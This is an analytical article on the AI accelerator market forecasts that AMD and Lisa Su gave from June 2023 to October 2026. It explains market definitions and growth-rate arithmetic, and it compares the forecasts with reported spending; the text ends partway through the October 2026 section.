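# AMD's forecasts of the AI accelerator market, 2023 to 2026, and how they compare with actual spending

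## AMD, AI accelerators and what a market-size forecast measures

Since June 2023, the American chip designer AMD and its chief executive, Lisa Su, have published a series of forecasts of the yearly market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models in data centers. The headline figure rose about tenfold in a little over three years, from $150 billion (for 2027) to nearly $1.5 trillion (for 2030). Su has said that many analysts thought even the earlier figures were too high. She gave the newest forecast on October 12, 2026, in a keynote at the Open Compute Project (OCP) Global Summit, a conference on data center hardware. 张 (2026) reported it for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn in *苏姿丰将2026年称为“推理之年”，AMD预测2030年CPU市场空间翻倍至2000亿美元*.

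### AMD, Nvidia and the custom chips

AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) designs processors for servers, PCs and embedded equipment, including the Instinct line of data center GPUs. A GPU is a programmable processor that does many calculations in parallel, and it is the main kind of AI accelerator. AMD reported revenue of $34.6 billion for 2025, and outside estimates attribute roughly a fifth of that to Instinct. The Next Platform's *AMD* (2025), an analysis in a trade publication, put Instinct sales at about $6.2 billion for the year. Visible Alpha (2026), which compiles Wall Street analysts' forecasts, projected that AMD's data center GPU revenue would grow 114% to $15 billion in 2026, which implies about $7 billion in 2025.

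Nvidia, the leading supplier, is on another scale. NVIDIA reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. AMD's data center revenue for its own third quarter was $8.5 billion, a company record, as Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, reported. That is a ratio of nearly thirteen to one, and the gap in accelerators alone is probably wider, since AMD's $8.5 billion includes a large business in ordinary server CPUs. (Nvidia's figure isn't pure accelerator revenue either. It includes a lot of networking equipment.)

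AMD is a distant second to Nvidia in data center GPUs. Creative Strategies' *AMD's AI Accelerator Business* attributed the gap to AMD's weaker software and networking, which held back the whole system, especially for training, and to Nvidia's customers already having its machines and knowing its tools. AMD's MI300X GPU itself performed well and had more memory than Nvidia's rival H100. Su's stated aim is a double-digit share of the data center AI market, which is more modest than overtaking Nvidia. In November 2025 she told analysts that AMD had a "very clear path" to that share, according to CRN Asia's *AMD sees 'very clear path' to double-digit share* (2025).

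The third force is the custom chip, an accelerator that a company designs for its own use, such as Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026), a review of AMD's July event by the analyst firm Futurum Group, noted an expectation that GPUs will remain the vast majority of the accelerator market through 2030, which would leave custom chips a minority.

### What comes with an accelerator

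A CPU, the general-purpose processor in every computer, is good at long chains of varied instructions, while an accelerator is good at doing the same simple arithmetic on huge blocks of numbers at once. A neural network consists mostly of that arithmetic. Accelerators are used for both training and inference. In training, the developer makes a model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference is running the finished model each time someone asks it a question or sets it a task.

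In *The Money AMD Is Chasing With Its Rackscale AI System Roadmaps*, Prickett Morgan (2026) reported Su's estimates that inference made up about 40% of the accelerator market in 2024 and half in 2025, and that it would make up about 60% in 2026. Su also said that the computing needs of training had grown fivefold every year since 2020. If both statements are right, inference is gaining share even though training is also growing very fast.

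An accelerator is of little use on its own. It needs CPUs to prepare and hand out the work, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and package with the processor so that data reaches it quickly enough. It also needs very fast links that let dozens of accelerators behave almost like one machine, and slower links that join those groups into a cluster. AMD now offers all of this in a rack-scale system named Helios. At the July launch, AMD (2026) described it as 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 server CPUs, connected by AMD's own networking. The rack holds about 31 terabytes of HBM by The Next Platform's figures, or about 430 gigabytes per GPU. 张 reported that volume shipments began in September 2026 and that OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and Anthropic were among the first customers.

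### Chips, systems and total investment

The size of the market depends on what is counted. Suppose, using invented prices, that a buyer pays $150 for a share of a finished rack: $80 for the processor, $20 for its HBM, $25 for the CPUs and networking chips around it, and $25 for the boards, cabinet, cooling, assembly and the server maker's profit. That purchase adds $80 to the market for processors, $100 to the market for accelerators, $125 to the market for data center chips, or $150 to the market for AI systems. All four figures are correct, and the largest is almost twice the smallest.

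AMD's figures are for chips. The Next Platform explained in November 2025 that AMD's data center market includes CPUs, GPUs with the HBM that AMD resells inside them, networking chips, and DPUs (processors that handle network traffic). It excludes software and the systems that server makers build from those parts. AMD's accelerator figure is narrower still and excludes CPUs, for which Su gave a separate forecast of more than $200 billion by 2030 in the October 2026 keynote. In the invented example, AMD's accelerator market is therefore the $100.

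Actual definitions differ just as much. At its July 2026 event, AMD put the 2025 accelerator market at $200 billion, according to GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030*, and the overall 2025 market for "compute infrastructure" at $365 billion, according to Outlook Business' *AMD sees compute mkt zooming to USD 2 trillion by 2030*. The second figure is over 80% higher because it covers everything AMD makes chips for, including PCs and other devices outside data centers. Combining the $200 billion for 2025 with the $2 trillion for 2030 would give a growth rate that AMD never forecast.

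Adding up the revenues of companies along a supply chain doesn't give the size of any market, because it counts some components more than once. A memory maker sells HBM to AMD, AMD sells a GPU containing that HBM to a server maker, and the server maker sells the finished rack to a cloud company. The price of the memory is included in all three sellers' revenues, so the sum of those revenues is larger than what the cloud company paid.

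### What "total addressable market" means

AMD forecasts the total addressable market (TAM) for AI accelerators. A TAM is the yearly sales open to all suppliers of a kind of product. The accelerator TAM includes custom chips, such as Google's TPU, as well as GPUs. The word "addressable" is a little generous here, because AMD cannot sell Google a TPU and can only persuade it to buy GPUs instead.

The most common mistake about a TAM is to read it as the forecaster's own sales. A 2025 repost of a Reuters story made this mistake in its headline, *Lisa Su Expects AMD Chip Sales to Hit $1 Trillion*. The $1 trillion was AMD's estimate of what all suppliers would sell into data centers in 2030. The story's first sentence said that AMD expected its own data center chip revenue to reach $100 billion a year within five years. GamesBeat reported that Su said in the July keynote that no one company could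 serve the whole market. AMD's share in 2025 was a little over 3%, based on its $200 billion estimate of that year's market and Instinct sales of $6 billion to $7 billion.

Total AI investment is larger still, because a company that builds an AI data center pays for land, buildings, power supply and cooling as well as chips. In August 2025 Nvidia forecast a market of $3 trillion to $4 trillion for AI infrastructure by the end of the decade. CRN Asia compared that with AMD's forecast of $1 trillion for data center chips. Both forecasts could come true, since most of the difference between them may come from what each company counted.

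Unmet demand is harder to separate out. In July 2026 Prickett Morgan wrote that demand for AI processing was exceeding supply, and that prices were rising for GPUs, CPUs, memory, switch chips and optical parts. A shortage limits the market's dollar sales because suppliers cannot fill every order, but it also raises the price of the orders they do fill. If suppliers ship the same million accelerators as last year for 20% more money, the market grows 20% even though buyers get no more accelerators than they did last year.

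Su told analysts that AMD's forecasts grew out of "lots of discussion with lots of customers" about the computing they would need. Those discussions gave AMD information about demand, but its forecasts can only be checked against sales. AMD could be right about what customers want in 2030 and still overestimate sales because the industry could not make enough chips. Its forecast could also prove accurate partly because of price rises it did not foresee.

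### Growth rates and baselines

AMD usually states a forecast as a starting value, an end value and a compound annual growth rate (CAGR), the constant yearly growth that would lead from one to the other:

CAGR = (end / start)^(1 / years) − 1

Suppose a market grows from $30 billion to $150 billion in four years. That is a fivefold increase, and the fourth root of 5 is about 1.495, so the CAGR is about 49.5%. At that rate, the market would grow from $30 billion to $45 billion in the first year, then to $67 billion, $100 billion and $150 billion. About $50 billion of the $120 billion increase would come in the last year and only $15 billion in the first, although the percentage growth is the same every year.

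Small differences in the growth rate compound in the same way. If the market grows from AMD's figure of $200 billion for 2025 at 40% a year, it reaches $1.08 trillion in 2030. At 45% it reaches $1.28 trillion, and at 50% it reaches $1.52 trillion. Raising the rate from 40% to 50% adds over $440 billion to the 2030 figure, more than twice the size of the 2025 market. No one can tell 45% growth from 46% growth in advance, yet that one percentage point moves the 2030 figure by about $45 billion, at least six times what AMD earned from data center GPUs in 2025.

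A forecast also depends on its starting value, or baseline, which is itself an estimate. Some sellers do not report their accelerator revenue separately, and a company that designs its own chips may report none at all. If the baseline is 10% too low and the growth rate is right, every later value is also 10% too low. AMD's July 2026 figures, as reported by GamesBeat, do not match exactly. They show the market growing 45% a year from $200 billion to $1.4 trillion in 2030, but that growth rate gives $1.28 trillion. Reaching $1.4 trillion would require either growth of nearly 48% a year or a baseline of about $218 billion. Rounding probably explains the difference of about $120 billion in the 2030 value.

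A CAGR also doesn't show how growth varies from year to year, because it depends only on the two end points. The Next Platform called it "a very rough tool" for this reason, and expected AI chip growth to be faster in the next couple of years than in the later years of the forecast. It added that Su thinks so too. The table compares two ways for a $30 billion market to reach $150 billion, one at a constant rate and the other with yearly growth of 100%, 60%, 30% and 20%.

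| Year | Constant growth | Fast growth first |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 1 | $45 billion | $60 billion |
| 2 | $67 billion | $96 billion |
| 3 | $100 billion | $125 billion |
| 4 | $150 billion | $150 billion |

After two years the second market is more than 40% above the implied path, and someone looking at it then might well wrongly conclude that the forecast was far too low.

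### How to test a forecast before its date

AMD's forecasts are for 2027, 2028 and 2030, so as of December 2026 none of them can be checked against its final year. When Su said in November 2025 that the earlier figures had turned out "probably closer to right than wrong", she was also judging from the trend so far. However, each forecast's baseline and growth rate imply a value for every year in between. For years that are over or nearly over, that value can be compared with what suppliers sold and what buyers spent.

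A forecast of the accelerator market has to be compared with actual spending on accelerators, not on racks or whole data centers. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so its annual results need to be shifted by a month to line up with AMD's.

Su expects growth to come early, which would put sales above the implied path in the first years. Sales well above the path in 2026 would therefore be good evidence that the forecast was not too high for that year, but weaker evidence about 2030. Sales only just on the path would already be behind Su's expected schedule.

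## The first four forecasts, June 2023 to June 2025

Su presented AMD's first four forecasts of the accelerator market in keynotes at the company's product events. In the first three, she gave a starting value, an end value and a growth rate. In June 2025 she said only that the market would be larger than she had previously forecast.

### June 2023: $150 billion in 2027

AMD gave its first forecast on June 13, 2023, at its Data Center and AI Technology Premiere in San Francisco. It expected the market to grow from $30 billion that year to $150 billion by 2027, or 50% a year, insideHPC reported. Bloomberg's *AMD Gives Peek at Upcoming Line of AI Processors* (2023) gives the 2027 figure as "more than" $150 billion. AMD afterwards said "over $150 billion", so Su probably meant $150 billion as a minimum.

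Her reason was that AI was still "very, very early" in its life cycle. At the same event, AMD presented the MI300X, a GPU for the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg, those models were already pushing data centers to their limits, and Nvidia had an advantage in supplying the chips.

AMD had very little accelerator revenue to extrapolate from. On its August 2023 earnings call (AMD, 2023), an analyst asked whether its GPU accelerator sales might come to about $500 million for the year, and Su answered that this might be a little high. Even $500 million would have been under 2% of a $30 billion market. Su also said that early revenue from the MI300 chips would come more from supercomputing than from AI, and that one supercomputer, El Capitan, accounted for several hundred million dollars. The forecast must therefore have rested mainly on what customers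 told AMD and on what AMD could see of its competitors' business.

On the same call, Su repeated the figure of over $150 billion, although AMD's data center revenue had just fallen 11% from a year earlier, to $1.3 billion. She said that AI projects were expanding while cloud companies economized on everything else and other businesses held back, and that the supply of AI chips was tight across the industry. In mid-2023, it was far from obvious that a forecast of 50% annual growth was too low.

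### December 2023: $400 billion in 2027

AMD replaced the forecast less than six months later, on December 6, 2023, at the launch of the MI300 chips. It now put the 2023 market at $45 billion and expected roughly $400 billion by 2027 (Cherney, 2023, *AMD forecasts $45 billion AI chip market this year*, Reuters). AMD had also raised its growth rate from 50% to 70% a year (Zafar, 2023, *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate*). Zafar dated the earlier estimate to "a year ago", but it was less than six months old. Growing from $45 billion to $400 billion in four years takes almost 73% a year, so AMD's 70% was a rounded figure.

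AMD's new forecast for 2027 was about 2.7 times its old one. This was the clearest of the company's three upward revisions between 2023 and June 2025 because the target year stayed the same.

AMD also raised its estimate of the 2023 market by half, from $30 billion in June to $45 billion in December, with less than four weeks of the year left. In June, it had probably both misjudged the current size of the market and underestimated how fast sales would grow by December.

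Nvidia's results alone had made AMD's June estimate hard to keep. Cherney reported that Nvidia's data center revenue had reached $29.12 billion so far that year, nearly as much as AMD had expected all suppliers to sell in 2023. Zafar put Nvidia's data center revenue for the latest quarter at $14.5 billion, up 279%. Some of that revenue came from networking equipment, which AMD does not count as accelerators. But Nvidia still had another quarter's sales to add, and analysts put its share of the AI chip market at only about 80%, including custom processors.

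At June's growth rate, the market would have reached $45 billion in 2024, but AMD now thought it had reached that size a year earlier. If AMD had raised the baseline but still expected fivefold growth, it would have forecast $225 billion for 2027. The other $175 billion in the new forecast came from expecting faster growth.

Zafar wrote that AMD had adjusted its estimates after looking at the pace of adoption, and Bajarin (2023), in *AMD Advancing AI Event*, attributed the increase to a faster build-out of AI infrastructure. That is a good reason to raise the baseline but a weaker reason to raise the growth rate as well, because companies that buy sooner than expected may only be bringing forward later purchases. In that case, higher spending in 2023 would mean slower growth afterwards.

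On AMD's January 2024 earnings call, Su raised the company's forecast for MI300 sales that year from $2 billion to $3.5 billion. The analyst Stacy Rasgon asked whether customers were simply buying earlier, and Su did not think so. She said customers had finished testing the chips sooner than AMD expected, and some had moved from pilot projects to full production. This was evidence about demand in 2024, but very weak evidence about 2027, because $3.5 billion is less than 1% of the $400 billion AMD forecast for that year.

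Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, faced the same doubts at a Morgan Stanley conference in 2024. Her interviewer said the forecast stood out because AMD's views of the market had always been conservative. According to Longport, Hu conceded that the number had surprised people in December but said the surprise now seemed unnecessary, pointing to the recent pace of generative AI.

### What the accelerator figure included

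Analysts were also unsure what the $400 billion covered. On the January 2024 call, Rasgon asked whether it was only the silicon or also servers and other hardware, and complained that Su had not quite answered a colleague's question about this. Su replied that the figure covered accelerator chips, not systems. On that call, AMD defined the market as GPUs and custom chips (application-specific integrated circuits, or ASICs), plus the memory and other parts in the same package. Hu added that memory was a big portion of the total.

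By that definition, separate CPUs do not count, but the MI300A, which combines a CPU and a GPU in one package, presumably counts in full.

Including memory matters because each accelerator has more of it every year. The MI300X of 2023 had up to 192 gigabytes, and the MI350 series, launched in June 2025, had 288. If memory is a big part of the price, a 50% increase in memory per chip can add a lot to the market's value even when suppliers sell no more accelerators.

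Su gave her fullest account of custom chips in September 2024, in an interview that appears in AMD's *Goldman Sachs Technology Communacopia and Technology Conference* (2024). She said custom chips would have a place in work that does not need the highest performance, and in narrow applications where the owner needs little programmability and does not replace its models every 12 months. She thought everything else favored GPUs, which would make up the "vast majority" of the $400 billion, but she did not give a precise share.

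AMD did not give a number for custom silicon until December 2025, when Hu said at a Barclays conference that the company had always expected it to be 20% to 25% of the market, according to the transcript from AMD (2025). On a market of $500 billion, that would be $100 billion to $125 billion a year. But Hu had just been talking about AMD's newer forecast of $1 trillion for all data center chips, so she may have meant a share of that larger market, which would be a higher share of accelerators alone.

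AMD counts both GPUs and custom chips, so the split between them does not directly change the total. But a company that designs its own accelerator does not pay a GPU seller's profit margin on it. If custom chips took a much larger share than AMD expected, the same amount of computing might cost less, which would make the market smaller in dollars.

It also affects how much of the market AMD can compete for. Su told Goldman Sachs that large customers could build their own chips on AMD's designs, as Sony and Microsoft do for their game consoles, and that AMD might offer this for data centers too. AMD calls this work "semi-custom". In December 2025, according to an AMD transcript, Su still cited the semi-custom business and still declined to call it an ASIC business. AMD may therefore be able to compete for some of the custom part of the market, if a customer wants a partner and not just a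 manufacturer.

AMD's definition of the market seems to have stayed the same through all four forecasts. Each time, AMD described the market as data center AI accelerators, and in December 2023 Su compared the new figures directly with those from June. Hu's claim that AMD had "always" counted custom chips is consistent with this, although she made it two years later. AMD did not move its headline figure to a wider market until November 2025.

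### October 2024: $500 billion in 2028

On September 9, 2024, Su still stood by the $400 billion figure. When Toshiya Hari of Goldman Sachs asked how her expectations had changed, she said AMD felt "very good" about the total. She added that the industry was still early in the AI computing cycle, and that training, inference and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use) would all need more computing.

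A month later, at the Advancing AI event in San Francisco on October 10, she said that AMD now expected the market to grow by more than 60% a year to $500 billion in 2028. She said that demand had exceeded expectations since the previous December and that investment was still increasing everywhere (AMD, *Advancing AI 2024 Event*, 2024). She attributed the increase to larger and more powerful models, new uses and wider adoption.

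In its press release, AMD (2024) also forecast that the market would reach $500 billion "by 2028". On AMD's next earnings call, Su compared the figure with the entire semiconductor industry's 2023 sales, which were about as large.

Although Su described demand more enthusiastically than before, this was a much smaller revision than the one in December 2023. The forecast rose from $400 billion to $500 billion, but AMD also moved the target year from 2027 to 2028 and lowered the stated growth rate from about 70% to just over 60%. Both forecasts could be right if growth slowed sharply in 2028, to 25%.

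A slide in AMD's *Advancing AI 2024* (2024) shows $45 billion in 2023, $500 billion in 2028 and growth of over 60% a year. The two values imply annual growth of about 62%. AMD kept 2023 as the starting year, although more than nine months of 2024 had passed. The slide has no estimate for 2024, even though the revised estimate for the current year had been the most informative part of the December 2023 forecast.

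The growth rate implies a 2024 figure of roughly $73 billion to $76 billion. One year's growth at 62% from $45 billion gives $73 billion. Su spoke of growth "over the next four years", and counting back four years from $500 billion at 60% gives $76 billion. The results are so close that it hardly matters which she had in mind.

AMD is the only source listed on the slide for these figures. Elsewhere in the presentation, AMD cited two outside research firms, Mercury Research for its share of the server CPU market and 650 Group for a claim about the cost of networking. The slide includes no method, number of chips or average price for the accelerator forecast. At a hypothetical price of $25,000 per accelerator, $500 billion would buy 20 million accelerators a year, and at $50,000 it would buy 10 million. The forecast is consistent with either number, but the two would require very different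 amounts of factory capacity, memory and electricity.

The presentation also opens with a standard legal notice that AMD's forward-looking statements reflect its beliefs only as of that day, and that it has no duty to update them unless the law requires it.

### June 2025: more than $500 billion in 2028

On June 12, 2025, at that year's Advancing AI event in Silicon Valley, Su recalled the $500 billion forecast and raised it without giving a new figure. Based on everything AMD could see, she said, the number would be "even higher, exceeding $500 billion in 2028" (AMD, 2025).

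She gave no new total, baseline or growth rate for the market as a whole, so nobody could tell how far AMD had raised its internal estimate. Her statement would be true of a market of $510 billion or $900 billion. The press still treated it as an increase. A caption in *AMD says new chips can top Nvidia's in booming AI chip field* (King, 2025) contrasts her earlier prediction of $500 billion with her new view that the market would exceed that figure.

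The one new number was for inference, which Su expected to grow by more than 80% a year for the next few years and to become the largest driver of AI computing. She based this on new uses and on reasoning models, which need much more computing for each answer because they work through a problem at length first. She also expected developers to make hundreds of thousands, and eventually millions, of models specialized for particular tasks or industries. She also pointed to AI agents, programs that act on their own over long periods, which she compared to billions of new virtual users of the world's computers.

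It isn't certain whether the 80% referred to dollars or to the amount of computing. The two differ because each new generation of chips does more work for the same money. If Su meant dollars, the figure is at least compatible with the older forecast. She later put inference at about 40% of the accelerator market in 2024. If the whole market was $73 billion that year and reaches $500 billion in 2028, and inference grows by exactly 80% a year, then inference goes from about $29 billion to $306 billion, or 61% of the market. Spending on training has to grow by about 45% a year to make up the rest.

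The total would exceed $500 billion only if training grew faster than 45% a year or inference growth exceeded 80% by some margin. Su may well have expected one or both, since she called training the permanent foundation of AI development, but she did not show her calculation.

A forecast that emphasized inference also suited AMD's products. Its chips had more memory than Nvidia's comparable ones, and since 2023 Su had presented this as their main advantage in running large language models. Her forecast for inference could still be right, but AMD's interest in it is a reason to want better evidence than a growth rate from a keynote. She again expected GPUs to make up the vast majority of the market, this time because algorithms were changing so fast that customers would want chips they could reprogram.

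She said agents were also creating a lot of ordinary work for CPUs, because they constantly use data and applications that run on conventional servers. The $500 billion does not include spending on CPUs for that work.

The table lists the four forecasts as AMD made them. All cover data center AI accelerators, including custom chips and the memory in the package.

| Date and event | Starting value | End value | Stated yearly growth | Su's or AMD's main reason |
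|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 13, 2023, Data Center and AI Technology Premiere | $30 billion in 2023 | Over $150 billion in 2027 | About 50% | AI was at a very early stage |
| December 6, 2023, MI300 launch | $45 billion in 2023 | About $400 billion in 2027 | About 70% | Customers were adopting AI faster than expected |
| October 10, 2024, Advancing AI | $45 billion in 2023 | $500 billion in 2028 | More than 60% | Demand had exceeded expectations, with larger models and wider use |
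| June 12, 2025, Advancing AI | None given | More than $500 billion in 2028 | None for the total; more than 80% for inference | Reasoning models, agents and new uses |

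## The forecasts for 2030, November 2025 to October 2026

In October 2025, Converge Digest reported that Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, had repeated the company's $500 billion forecast for 2028 in a keynote at the OCP Global Summit, with the same starting value and growth rate as before. A month later, AMD changed the forecast year to 2030 and began counting a wider range of chips.

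### November 2025: more than $1 trillion for data center chips

Su gave the new forecast on November 11, 2025, at AMD's Financial Analyst Day in New York, where the company explains its long-term plans to investors. AMD expected the data center market to grow by more than 40% a year and to exceed $1 trillion in 2030. The event was the first since 2022, according to Business Day's *AMD expects data centre market to reach $1-trillion by 2030* (2025), which quotes Su calling data centers "the largest growth opportunity out there".

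The new figure was twice the $500 billion that AMD had been using, but it also covered more products. CRN Asia pointed out that the $500 billion was for accelerators only, while the $1 trillion was for all the kinds of data center chips that AMD sells, including CPUs and networking. The new forecast also included two more years of growth. The doubling alone is therefore weak evidence that AMD had become more optimistic about accelerators.

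A market that grows 40% a year for five years becomes about 5.4 times as large, so a $1 trillion market in 2030 would have been worth about $186 billion in 2025. AMD said "more than" for both the growth rate and the market size, so this is only a rough estimate of its 2025 baseline.

The reposted Reuters story misreported this forecast as AMD's own sales. Su kept to the $1 trillion figure for at least six months. In May 2026 she told an audience in Taipei that the data center market alone could pass $1 trillion within three to four years, and that it would need CPUs, GPUs and custom chips.

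### July 2026: about $1.4 trillion for accelerators alone

On July 23, 2026, at the Advancing AI event in San Francisco, AMD resumed forecasting accelerators separately. Its keynote slides (AMD, 2026) show a market of about $200 billion in 2025 and about $1.4 trillion in 2030. AMD stated a growth rate of "more than 45%" a year, which is consistent with those two figures, though some press reports gave the rate as a flat 45%.

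The new accelerator forecast was larger than November's forecast for accelerators, CPUs and networking combined. Its 2025 baseline of $200 billion was also above the $186 billion that November's forecast implied for the wider market, so AMD had probably raised its estimate for 2025 as well as its forecast for 2030.

Su recalled that at the previous year's event AMD had put the accelerator market at about $500 billion by 2028, although the figure dated from October 2024. She said it had felt like a very big number then, but now "it looks conservative". In a transcript of the keynote, *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), she also admitted that it was hard to show any market figures because AMD changed its view every few months in response to what customers were saying.

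She said the market for accelerators alone, at $1.4 trillion, would approach by 2030 the size of the entire semiconductor market in 2026. In 2024 she had similarly compared the $500 billion forecast with the industry's 2023 sales. If both comparisons are right, the industry's sales nearly tripled in about three years.

She again expected GPUs to make up the vast majority of the accelerator market, and again gave their programmability as the reason.

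AMD also forecast a total processor market of about $2 trillion in 2030, up from $365 billion in 2025. According to AMD's press release *AAI 2026* (2026), this covers processors for data centers, PCs, edge devices (machines that process data where they collect it, such as robots) and embedded equipment. The total includes accelerators and server CPUs, for which AMD also gave separate figures.

| Market | 2025 | 2030 | Yearly growth implied |
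|---|---|---|---|
| Data center AI accelerators | $200 billion | $1.4 trillion | 48% |
| Server CPUs | $26 billion | $220 billion | 53% |
| Everything else (by subtraction) | $139 billion | $380 billion | 22% |
| Total | $365 billion | $2 trillion | 41% |

The remainder is very approximate because AMD rounded both of the large 2030 figures. If the unrounded accelerator forecast was $1.44 trillion, the remainder falls to $340 billion. An error of that size would not change the general picture. Accelerators and server CPUs made up about 62% of the total in 2025, and AMD expected them to make up about 81% in 2030. PCs and embedded chips add to the $2 trillion figure but contribute little of the growth.

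### AMD's argument from tokens, inference and agents

Su began her case with the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that AI models process. She said the world was using more than 35 quadrillion tokens a month, and AMD's slides put the increase over the previous two years at 158 times. Monthly use must therefore have been about 220 trillion tokens two years earlier and have grown by an average of more than twelvefold a year.

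AMD expected spending on accelerators to grow far more slowly than that, sevenfold in five years. The main reason for the gap is that tokens keep getting cheaper. Later in the same keynote, AMD said that its new MI455X GPU cuts the cost of a token to as little as one-eighteenth of what it was on the previous generation, the MI355X. A buyer who got that full improvement would have to use 18 times as many tokens to spend as much as before.

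Rapid growth in tokens is therefore good evidence of demand for AI, but it supports a forecast in dollars only if use keeps rising faster than the cost of a token falls. By AMD's estimates, use did rise faster between 2023 and 2025, when the accelerator market grew from $45 billion to $200 billion. Su expected this to continue because better models attract more use, more use requires more computing, and more computing produces better models. She did not say how far prices would fall by 2030 or how much use would have to grow to offset the fall.

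She then said that 2026 was the first year in which the world used more AI computing to run models than to train them, with inference taking roughly 60% of global capacity. Prickett Morgan instead describes the 60% as a share of the accelerator market. These measures differ because the capacity in use includes chips bought in earlier years, perhaps for training, while the market includes only the current year's purchases.

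If the percentages do apply to spending, the forecast depends heavily on inference, which would account for about four-fifths of the market's growth in 2026. At the growth rate in AMD's July forecast, the accelerator market would rise from $200 billion in 2025 to about $295 billion in 2026. With inference going from half of the market to 60%, spending on it would grow by 77%, from $100 billion to $177 billion. That is close to the 80% growth rate that Su forecast for inference in June 2025. Spending on training would grow by only 18%, from $100 billion to $118 billion.

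An 18% rise can be consistent with her statement that training computing grows fivefold every year, because AMD's chart for that statement plots individual models, such as GPT-4 and Grok 4, by the amount of computing that went into each. The computing used for the largest models can grow much faster than the industry's total spending on training, partly because newer chips do more work per dollar and partly because a few very large projects can take a bigger share of the total.

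A forecast based on inference can fail for a different reason from one based on training. A developer can decide to spend more on training before the new model has earned anything. Inference grows with use, so users, advertisers or the developer's investors have to keep paying for that use.

Agents were the most recent part of the argument. Su said that an agent can take dozens of steps to reach a single goal, reasoning, calling on other software, fetching data and then reasoning again. Agents can therefore need a lot of computing even if people give them relatively few tasks. For example, if a chatbot runs its model once per question and an agent runs its model 30 times per task, agents given a tenth as many tasks as chatbots get questions would still need three times as much computing, assuming that each run is the same size.

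She expected the number of agents to grow from millions to billions, but said their use had started to accelerate only in the previous five or six months. AMD was therefore extending a trend about six months old to 2030. According to one of AMD's slides, 95% of surveyed enterprises expected to use agentic AI by 2027. That is a reason to expect wide adoption, but such a survey counts a company that runs one small agent the same as one that runs a million.

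AMD's customers may have better evidence, since they know their own plans, but AMD has a financial stake in at least one of them. At the July event, Su announced a $5 billion investment in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and planned to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's Helios racks. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* listed this stake among the industry's circular financing arrangements, in which suppliers fund the companies that buy from them. It also cautioned that AMD's projections were a vendor's forecasts and that the performance comparisons came from AMD's own benchmarks.

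In *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy*, the research firm TBR expects AMD to take accelerator share from Nvidia through 2030, but treats AMD's $1.4 trillion forecast as "a best-case scenario". Helios could succeed even if the market is much smaller than AMD forecast.

### Server CPUs: from $60 billion to about $220 billion

AMD raised its forecast for server CPUs even faster than its forecast for accelerators. In the July keynote, Su said that in the previous year AMD had expected the CPU market to grow by 18% to 20% a year, to $60 billion.

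AMD doubled that figure on its first-quarter earnings call in May 2026. Wccftech's *AMD Doubles Server CPU Forecast to $120 Billion* quotes Su as expecting the market to grow more than 35% a year, to over $120 billion by 2030. She cited the demand AMD was seeing and a "structural increase" in the need for CPUs because of agents. In July the company raised the forecast again, to about $220 billion on its slides, with growth of more than 50% a year. Su rounded this down to "over 200 billion" in her speech.

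These revisions are easier to interpret than those for accelerators. The 2030 figures and stated growth rates imply a 2025 market of $24 billion to $26 billion in the original forecast and about $27 billion in the May one. AMD's July slides put it at about $26 billion. The starting point and the target year hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from AMD expecting faster growth.

Jean Hu and Matt Ramsay, AMD's head of investor relations, discussed the forecast at a Bank of America technology conference on June 2, 2026, for which AMD (2026) published a transcript. The investment newsletter Semicon Alpha reported that they divided the CPU market into three parts:

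- CPUs for ordinary computing, a market of $25 billion to $30 billion in 2025 that was growing steadily but more slowly
- CPUs that direct the GPUs in an AI server, known as head nodes or host nodes
- CPUs in separate racks that run agents' work

Hu argued that the separate agent racks would make up more than half of the $120 billion market, or over $60 billion. That is more than AMD had earlier expected from all server CPUs. Ordinary computing accounted for nearly all of AMD's $26 billion estimate of the 2025 market, so agent racks were almost none of it.

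The growth would come from the work an agent does between runs of the model, such as searching a company's databases, executing code or processing the results of the last step. CPUs do this work, and AMD calls the servers for it "sandboxes" because each agent gets an isolated space to run its programs.

Citi expects agents to raise the ratio of CPUs to GPUs from about one to four in ordinary inference to at least one to one, the Chinese financial site 金融界 (JRJ) reported in *年内暴涨182%！AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年”* (2026). A Helios rack has 18 CPUs and 72 GPUs, a one-to-four ratio, so under Citi's assumption a customer running agents would need at least another 54 CPUs in other racks. Citi forecasts that the CPU market will grow from $29 billion in 2025 to $300 billion in 2030, with agents accounting for 52% of the 2030 market. Citi's and AMD's forecasts therefore both depend heavily on agents, which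 were a very small use of CPUs in 2025.

AMD has a lot to gain if its server CPU forecasts are right. Su said that the company had reached a record 46% of server CPU revenue, a far larger share than it has in accelerators. But the CPU revisions also cast doubt on the accelerator forecast. AMD nearly quadrupled its 2030 forecast for server CPUs within about a year, even though that is an old market in which it has a large share. It has much less experience of accelerators, and there is little reason to think that its error there will be smaller.

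### September 2026: $2 trillion again

In September AMD executives spoke at a Citi technology conference. SentiSense's *AMD lifts its 2030 AI market estimate to $2 trillion*, a summary on an investor website, reported that the company had raised its estimate of the AI chip market to $2 trillion by 2030. AMD had already given $2 trillion in July as a total that includes PCs and embedded chips. The September figure was most likely the same total, mislabeled as AI chips alone. Otherwise, AMD would have raised its accelerator forecast by over 40% in two months, and Su's figure in October would have been a large cut.

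Some reports of a Goldman Sachs technology conference in the same month gave a total of $2 trillion to $3 trillion. That range is too uncertain to treat as a separate forecast, because it is unclear who, if anyone, at AMD gave it or which products it covers.

### October 2026: nearly $1.5 trillion for accelerators

Su gave the most recent figure at the OCP Global Summit on Monday, October 12, 2026. 张 gives that date, and the Chinese news agency 财联社 (Cailianshe), in *AMD苏姿丰：2026将是“AI推理元年”* (2026), places the speech on Monday, US Eastern time. On the same day, Killian (2026) covered the launch of AMD's Helion rack, which Su presented at the summit, in *AMD Unveils Helion Racks With 32,768 Zen 6 EPYC Cores*. Some accounts give the date as October 13, probably because of the time difference with China.

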